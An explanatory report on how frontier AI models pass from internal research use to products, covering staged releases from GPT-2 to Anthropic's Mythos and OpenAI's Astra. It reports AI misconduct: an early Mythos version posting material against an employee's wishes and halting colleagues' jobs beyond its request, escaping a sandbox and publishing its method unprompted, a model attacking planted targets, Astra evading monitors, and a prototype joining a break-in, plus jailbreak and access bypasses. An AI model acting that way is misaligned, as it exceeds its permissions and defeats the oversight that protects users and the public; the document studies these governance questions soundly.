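# Governing AI models as they move from research to product

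## What separates a research model from a product?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on text and other data. Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Each starts as a research model that its developer studies internally, and many become products that almost anyone can pay to use. The laws, company policies and working norms that constrain developers often treat research models and products very differently.

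In ordinary usage, a research model is one that its developer says is for study or testing, and a product is one that outsiders can use for their own purposes. The distinction matters because each obligation begins to apply at a certain event, called a trigger, such as the start of training, the first use of a model inside the company, or its release to people outside. A developer whose model still counts as research under a given rule may have no obligations under that rule yet.

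### From pretraining to general release

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's early history is unusually well documented, mostly in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, usually published at release. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, restricting access, and protecting its weights from theft.

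Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of data, from which it learns general patterns. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used public web text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. At this stage, only the developer's staff can run the model. They have not yet trained it to refuse anything, so its safeguards are the controls on who can access it. Outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them.

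In post-training, which follows, engineers turn the raw model into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. They save copies, called snapshots, and test them while training continues, so "build, test, use" is only a rough order. The tests of Mythos Preview covered its ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, its hacking skill, and its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers including cyberattacks and loss of control. Such testers get access to a model before the public does, but only by invitation.

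After development comes internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes the two stages by whether the system is already performing tasks and generating value. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached internal deployment on 24 February 2026, when staff got the first early version. Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as the checks made during training looked satisfactory. This time, for 24 hours, it kept the model out of tools that would let it act on company systems, while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leadership lifted the block.

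The most worrying behaviour did not come to light in the 24 hours. During internal use, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. One early version was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public web page against the employee's wishes. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs that colleagues were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed these versions. Its tests had not put enough pressure on the model in long working sessions, where rare failures tend to appear.

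Companies often have weaker safeguards for internal use of a model than for customers' use. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read proprietary code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, and whose standing instructions users can rewrite. Outsiders learn almost nothing about this use because there are no customer complaints or reviews. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may use some of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems run.

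Developers' practices have become stricter since the spring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes encrypted snapshots, alignment tests that a model must pass before wide internal use, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI attributes these measures partly to its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In a frontier safety policy, a developer publishes its own rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, and when. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy.

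Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after its staff had started using it. The partners were organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, and the terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic kept the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also published the system card, its first for a model it was not making generally available.

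On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both had the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Fable 5 was for general use and carried classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about matters such as hacking or frontier biology and either block them or pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 had the relevant classifiers lifted and went only to vetted partners. Some customers had tried Fable 5 before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The differences between the mass-market product and the restricted tool lay entirely outside the weights, and any rule that sorts "models" into research and product has to account for that.

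OpenAI also widened access to Astra in stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. The most advanced hacking-related functions were initially limited to a small group of testers.

After general release, people the developer did not choose can examine a model, and its safeguards and availability may still change. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases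 but flags more harmless coding requests, and restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The current version is in most respects an ordinary commercial product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and describes programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards. Developers also build products around a finished model. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had added an appendix to the system card about always-on agents that run on it.

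All of these later corrections depend on the developer keeping the weights private. If the weights are open, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, the developer cannot suspend access to copies already downloaded or add a classifier to them. The developer can therefore be sure only of changes made before release.

### Why labs test with the safeguards off

Much of the testing described above used versions of a model that no customer would ever get. One is the "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training and filters that make a model decline harmful requests. Testers use it because when an ordinary model refuses to help with a pathogen, they learn very little about what information it could provide. That information matters if someone later finds a way past the refusals or steals the weights. Anthropic therefore ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots and on a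 helpful-only version, and reported the highest score from any of them as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

Switching safeguards off also lets a developer examine one layer of protection at a time. OpenAI tests how well Astra itself resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) without the additional classifiers that would normally catch many of them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports another experiment, in which researchers took the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous top model, went for the targets in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. Customers used Sol with safeguards on, so the 56% figure does not describe what they saw, but it does show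 how much of this behavior the safeguards may have been preventing.

The method has weaknesses. Trials with human experts take a long time, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5. It expected the snapshot's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to those of the final model but did not compare the two directly. Even the snapshot showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Testing a helpful-only model gives the most accurate measurement of a dangerous ability, but it also removes some of the barriers to using that ability, so safety depends mainly on containment in the test environment. Kwon and Casper note that companies also often use helpful-only models for research and development, where a model that never refuses is more useful and the users are employees the company knows.

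### Four tests of "research"

People may call a model "research" because of why the developer is running it, who can use it, whether anyone pays for it, or what it can affect. They rarely say which they mean.

Defining research by its purpose is closest to how scientists talk. Under this definition, a model counts as research if the developer runs it to learn something. But outsiders must rely on the developer's word about the purpose, and one activity can have two purposes. For example, Anthropic's staff used early versions of Mythos Preview for their own work, and those same sessions provided much of the evidence about its faults.

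Access looks easier to verify, but it only settles the clear cases. A model is research if only its developer can use it and a product if the general public can. For a good part of its life, a modern model falls between the two, because government testers, pilot users and infrastructure companies outside the developer have access but the general public does not.

A test based on money has the advantage that sales leave records, but it misses value that doesn't come from sales. Kwon and Casper argue that automating scarce expertise, especially AI research, gives a company an edge too valuable to forgo, and that some systems may be worth more to their owner in private use than on the market. Under this test, a model that helps design its successor but never earns money directly would always count as research.

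The remaining test is what the model can reach and change, whether that is text on one person's screen, a company's code or the open internet. This test tracks harm more closely than the others, but it is also the hardest to apply in advance. In one exercise, Anthropic placed an early version of Mythos Preview on an isolated computer that could contact only a few online services. Anyone judging from that design would have expected the model to be able to affect almost nothing. A simulated user told the model to break out and send a message to the researcher in charge. It gained broad internet access, sent the message and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. The escape was limited, because the model did not gain access to its own weights or Anthropic's internal systems.

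Suppose a company releases a free chatbot on the open web and says it wants to gather feedback. The chatbot is research if classified by its purpose. It is also research if classified by whether it makes money, at least until a paid version appears. But it is a product if classified by access, because anyone can use it. Its effects depend on what people do with its answers, and following bad medical advice is no less harmful because the advice was free. Two officials, one classifying by purpose and the other by access, would reach opposite conclusions about the same service without either making a mistake.

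### Harm before sale

Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in recent AI laws to assumptions that lawmakers inherited from product regulation. These assumptions are that development and use are separate in time, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties begin when the product enters the market. They work well enough for a kettle, because a faulty one may burn an engineer in the workshop but cannot burn the public until a shop sells it.

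Some of this carries over to AI. Release does add risk, because it gives access to people the developer has not vetted and organisations it does not control. When Fable 5 became generally available, Anthropic added to its assessment the possibility that the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Outsiders can also see and date a model's entry to the market. A model in internal use may change from week to week with no version number, so a rule that starts at internal use is harder to write and to check.

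Much can go wrong before an AI model becomes a product. Employees may give an internal model privileges that no customer would get. Thieves can take weights that the company has never sold, and Anthropic judged that a determined, sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of obtaining the unfiltered biological abilities of Mythos 5. Regulators in other dangerous fields step in before a product is sold. Kwon and Casper point to inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants, and to drug companies that must submit their trial protocols before testing begins. Some AI laws define deployment broadly enough to cover internal use, but others could miss serious incidents if they apply only at market entry. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its prototypes took part in a break-in at the AI repository Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A market-entry rule would never have applied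 to that prototype because OpenAI never intended to release it.

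## What has releasing models in stages achieved?

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps between internal use and general sale. The steps can be by model size, group of users or function, and the developer leaves time between them to see what happens. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by current standards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic returned to it in 2026 for models that can break into well-defended computer systems. The companies have mostly set the steps themselves, so the evidence comes largely from voluntary practice.

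### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights) and could continue a prompt for a page or more, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but it hoped to keep their number small for a while so that the field could discuss what to publish. It said it was not sure the decision was right.

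The February post promised only another public discussion in six months, with no commitment to further releases. OpenAI introduced the idea of stages in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters, shared the two larger ones with selected partners, and released large samples of text from all four versions. It published a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement. The samples let researchers start building detectors for the full model's writing six months before the public could download it. Releasing them was probably the best idea in the process, because they were much more useful to people building detectors than to spammers.

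Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe what OpenAI and four partner institutions studied during GPT-2's staged release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that, in an early round, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. Kreps and McCain then automated the process and asked readers about clarity, accuracy and believability. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI treated the small final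 increase as a reason to release the full model. That is fair, but it also means that most of the persuasive power was already public by August.

Synthetic text was harder to detect than the headline accuracy figures suggest. On a test where half the samples were human, so guessing would score 50%, a simple classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. A better detector, which OpenAI built on another language model, reached about 95% on the full GPT-2. Three months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need about 99.9% to 99.99%. Accuracy needs to be very high when few posts are synthetic. If 100 posts out of 10,000 are synthetic and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it catches 95 synthetic posts but wrongly flags 495 human ones, so most of the posts it flags are human.

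Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on a small model's text did badly on a larger model's, although detectors trained on the larger model's text worked well on the smaller one's. This is a problem for any release staged by size, because the defences that outsiders build against the public version may fail against the next one. OpenAI avoided the problem with GPT-2 by sharing samples from the full model in May, which it could do only because it had already trained that model.

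Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was feasible by training copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material until they produced ideologically consistent text. OpenAI also watched online forums for plans to misuse the model. It found some discussion, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. It could not see what criminal groups or states were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The lack of visible misuse is also weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because few people outside OpenAI and its partners had it during the nine months of staged release.

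By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that it could be done. By November, other organisations had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 would have done little to limit access to such models.

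Some researchers suspected from the start that the caution was a form of publicity, and the press was unkind when the full model came out, as the title of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) suggests. The suspicion has some basis. OpenAI itself thought that media coverage of its announcement had prompted the forum talk about misuse. It also kept to its schedule after larger models had appeared elsewhere, saying that it wanted to give the field a test case of a full staged release, a reason that has little to do with danger. However, a company that wanted only attention had no need to negotiate sharing agreements, give its best model to outside researchers, or publish figures that made its own detector look inadequate. OpenAI's motives may well have been mixed, but the studies are useful either way.

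OpenAI got the time it wanted for study, and it learned things about readers and detectors that it had not known in February. It made more modest progress on defences. It released a detector that it said nobody should rely on alone, and the public heard that it should be more sceptical. Other developers adopted the norm for a while. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, their own generator of fake news, and AI21 Labs released only a model about as large as those already public. But coordination depended on goodwill and on knowing whom to ask. OpenAI mostly could not find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got, so it chose release dates without knowing how much time its caution gained.

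### Interfaces, licences and leaks

OpenAI released GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020 without publishing its weights. It offered the model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the model's reply. Applicants joined a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped in November 2021. OpenAI staged this release by giving more people access to the same model, rather than by publishing larger versions for everyone as it had with GPT-2. Through the API, OpenAI could monitor how customers used GPT-3, change the filters, close accounts and charge for use. The API therefore made the release reversible and also turned the research model into a product.

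Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later arranged the release options on a single scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The scale runs from fully closed to fully open, with staged release, a hosted demonstration, an API and downloadable weights in between, in that order. Developers keep more control near the closed end, but outsiders can examine less of the system. Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it is a way of moving along it, while the other options are fixed levels of access. Solaiman noted that stages have no standard length, and that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

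A model can also move along the scale against its developer's wishes. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to approved researchers under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove the files but could not recover copies people had already downloaded.

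In July 2023 Meta released the successor, Llama 2, with a licence that allowed most commercial uses. The leak of the first version had left Meta very little time to learn from the period of research access. The first version's licence still restrained companies that cared about the law, since a business can hardly build a product on weights it has no right to use. It did nothing about anonymous users, who were the most likely to misuse the model. Once Meta had handed over the weights, even to a short list of researchers, one careless or dishonest recipient could end the restricted stage by leaking them.

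### Mythos Preview: from internal use to general sale

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, cites this gap as an example of risks that rules for external release may miss. The worst known misbehaviour of early versions happened during those weeks. The usual staged release starts when outsiders get access, so it does not protect against what a model does inside the company before then.

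Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that accompanied the announcement. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

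Anthropic's reason was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected others to build such models soon, and it wanted the owners of important software to fix its flaws first. It said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it would develop safeguards, test them on a less dangerous model in its Opus series, and eventually offer models with the same level of ability to everyone. This was close to OpenAI's method with GPT-2, which was to learn from a weaker model before releasing a stronger one, except that Anthropic was testing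 safeguards rather than the model's effect on readers.

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had got past the access controls on Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) added that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location using information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had reportedly used the model regularly since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

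Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. The Mythos case supports this, and the weak point was a supplier rather than one of the software companies Anthropic had carefully chosen. The intruders reportedly got to use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut them out once it knew about them, which Meta could never do with LLaMA. Anthropic was also lucky that the intruders seem to have been more curious than malicious.

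On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company had also learned that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now slower than finding them. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not repaired, so the number of discoveries overstates how much the head start had improved security.

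In the same post, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the new safeguards as robust enough, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. The final tests may have finished that week, or the earlier post may have been out of date when it appeared. Outsiders cannot tell, and this is a weakness of any stage that ends when the developer declares itself satisfied.

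Anthropic did publish some of the evidence. People seeking rewards for breaking the safeguards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic had deliberately made the filters too strict. They caught most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, but were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The company also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

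US export controls interrupted general release after three days. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and announced the shutdown the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company objected that the reported bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, that other public models could do the same, and that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases. Access also returned in stages. The government first let a select group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported, and ended the controls on Fable 5 the following week. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, reviewed the repaired safeguards beforehand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable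 5 as US lifts export controls*.

The restricted tier remained after the general model's release. In October, Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and the original Glasswing members moved into one of them.

### Was Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict?

In April, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview revived an old complaint about GPT-2. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement seemed overhyped because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Most researchers could not evaluate it, but this was less true of governments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from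 earlier ones, with significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

The research group Epoch AI published the fullest outside review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), two days after the release of Fable 5. The review treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as different skills, both of which an attacker needs. For example, someone might find a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory, but to exploit it they must work out the exact input that corrupts the memory in a useful way.

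Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, was two or three months ahead. Some people had argued that the two models were about equal, but Epoch AI found that several early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview than the one partners received in April, and others relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

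The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The $100 million in credits may explain part of the rise, since any competent model will find many flaws if enough money is spent on searching. The security company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used networking software that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

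This supports a restriction, though on narrower grounds than Anthropic gave in its announcement. Attackers could already find many flaws with public models. Open access to Mythos Preview would mainly have helped them turn those flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI expected that wide access would force defenders to patch much faster or suffer many more break-ins. A few months' lead in exploitation is a good reason to let defenders go first for a few months, but not to restrict access for long, because the lead disappears as other developers catch up. Anthropic expected many of them to do so within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

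### Astra: stages by function

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said its tests could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy, and that it would slow both development and release, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The company confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, called Critical, and released the model two days later. It had spent part of the intervening weeks improving the model's refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its test of attempts to jailbreak the model for hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

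Simon Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plan to give paying customers access only days after the first organisations. A few days is long enough to notice an overloaded server or a filter that blocks too much, but too short for the kind of research that OpenAI's partners did on GPT-2, so this part of the launch barely counts as a stage.

The more serious restriction was on who could use which of the model's capabilities. The "alpha testers" who first got Astra's most advanced hacking functions included the US government and people who protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name the organisations and said it would widen access once it was confident that the model was properly calibrated and useful to defenders. The next step was Daybreak Blue, one of two levels of access for approved defenders that OpenAI had introduced in August in *Expanding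 Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) explains that Daybreak removes many of the filters that block most cybersecurity prompts in OpenAI's ordinary models.

OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses outside the programme that were trying to repair their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra's safeguards can also mistake harmless work for an attack, including long tasks that have nothing to do with security. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action, while a task running through the API stops.

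Members of the restricted group are customers as well as testers. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue. In November the company offered Daybreak members a specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. The safety reasons for restricting access can still be sincere, but a company that earns money from selective access has some reason to keep it going after the danger has passed and to admit customers whom a cautious tester would turn away.

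### The cases compared

| Case | What the developer held back | For how long | What it learned | Could it reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The three larger versions | Nearly nine months for the largest | How far readers believed the text; why detectors fell short; little visible misuse | No. Published weights stayed public |
| GPT-3, 2020 | The weights, and access for people on the waiting list | Over a year for the waiting list; the weights indefinitely | How customers used the model, mostly visible to OpenAI alone | Yes, by closing accounts or changing filters |
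| LLaMA, 2023 | The weights, from everyone except approved researchers | About a week, until the leak | Little in the time available | No |
| Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 2026 | The model at first, then its hacking and biology functions | Nine weeks from announcement to general release; some functions longer | Repairs lag behind discoveries; suppliers can be the weak point; safeguards needed fixing after launch | Yes. Anthropic switched off access within a day |
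| Astra, 2026 | The whole model at first, then its advanced hacking functions | About four weeks of announced delay; some functions longer | How to strengthen refusals and monitoring; little is public about the alpha testers' findings | Yes, by closing accounts or changing filters |

The time between release stages has shrunk while the risks have grown. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2, which could write passable fake news. Anthropic took nine weeks to go from announcing a model that could take control of a Linux server to selling one of the same class to the public. Some of the difference is reasonable. OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back, so it had to learn what it could before release, whereas Anthropic could release Fable 5, find a weakness and repair it. Competition also limits how long a pause is useful. In 2019, others had published larger models before OpenAI finished releasing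 GPT-2.

Reversal has its own limits, however. A developer can end access, but it cannot erase what users have already obtained, such as a working exploit or a large set of answers for training a rival model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a classifier for the second possibility. Ending access also does little good if the developer does not notice the harmful action. OpenAI runs automated monitors on Astra whenever a customer lets it use tools, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to.

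The term "staged release" fits GPT-2, whose last stage reached everyone, better than it fits the 2026 releases. In 2026 the general public got a filtered version while approved users kept a more capable one, and both companies have since built permanent programmes around that difference. Glasswing began as a temporary head start and has become something closer to a licence that a private company grants. As with any licence, it matters who qualifies, who decides, and whether someone who is turned down can appeal.

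*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because testers chosen by the developer may fear losing their access if they publish something unflattering. Neither Glasswing nor Daybreak has such a board, though Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might one day take over Glasswing's work. The June suspension shows why wider testing matters. Anthropic, two governments and several private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the bypass that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, a company large enough not to worry much about losing access as a tester.

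## Does a "research preview" meet the same commitments?

A research preview is a public or semi-public launch that the developer describes as experimental. Companies have used such labels for some very popular AI systems, including the first version of ChatGPT. Since July 2023, most leading developers have promised governments that they will test their most capable models and publish what they find. Those promises make no exception for experimental releases, so as written they cover previews as well as finished products. However, the promises are voluntary, and in early 2025 several companies released models and published the safety report weeks later or not at all.

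### ChatGPT and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses, and that ChatGPT would be free during the "research preview". Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it an "early demo", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI also gave a safety argument for the release. It described the launch as a step in "iterative deployment", in which the developer releases a series of systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. OpenAI said that lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, its model for writing code, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards.

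*More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reported at the time that a million people signed up for ChatGPT within about a week. Judged by access, ChatGPT was already a product. Its release did not break any promise to a government, because OpenAI had not yet made the promises discussed here. The main outside check on management was OpenAI's board, which was responsible for the organisation's non-profit mission.

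Helen Toner, who was on the board at the time, later said that management had not told the directors about the launch. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported. She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so this is one side's account of a bitter dispute. If her account is accurate, the research label may partly explain why management didn't tell the board, since managers have less reason to consult a board about what they see as a demo than about a major product launch.

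Google used similar wording for Bard, the rival chatbot that it opened to the public in 2023 as an "experiment". Google later renamed the chatbot Gemini and used the experimental label again for one of the models inside it.

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, reportedly tested GPT-4 with users in India in late 2022, before the two companies' joint safety board had given its required approval. If so, some members of the public were using GPT-4 months before its official launch in March 2023. Labeling the test a "research preview" would have made little difference, because the board could protect those users only if the companies waited for its decision.

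### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The fullest public dispute about an experimental label concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched on 25 March 2025. Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, called the "experimental" model the company's most advanced for complex tasks. Google offered it immediately to developers and paying Gemini app subscribers, and said prices for larger-scale use would follow within weeks. On 29 March it opened the model to all users of the app, saying in a post reproduced by Android Authority (2025) that it wanted to get the model into "more people's hands asap". TIME puts the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

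Google did not publish a model card, its name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The White House promise was the most specific about reporting. For public releases more powerful than the state of the art, Google was to report safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming".

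According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, explained more fully on 3 April that there was no card because the release was experimental. Doshi said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that Google would publish the card when the model went into full production. But by then Google had offered the model to every user of its app, so the release was not limited in the way a small trial would be. The main limit left was on how much each person could use it.

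The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. By then Google was calling the model a "preview", but it was the same model as the experimental one from March, according to a footnote in a later version of the card. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave detailed scores for mathematics, coding and other skills. The safety results were much thinner, consisting mainly of five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on matters such as how often the new model broke content rules and how preachy its refusals sounded. The card listed tests for dangerous capabilities among the work done before release but gave no results for them, and it did not mention outside testers.

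Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suspected that Google had either not finished its safety tests before the launch or decided to withhold the results until a later stage of release. Google said that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was inaccurate.

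Google added the missing results in a 17-page update on 28 April, 34 days after the launch. The 9 May version explains how they fit into the company's frontier safety policy. Google sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without stronger safeguards, and places alert thresholds well below them. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. On this basis, Google had been confident from its tests of Gemini 2.0 that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

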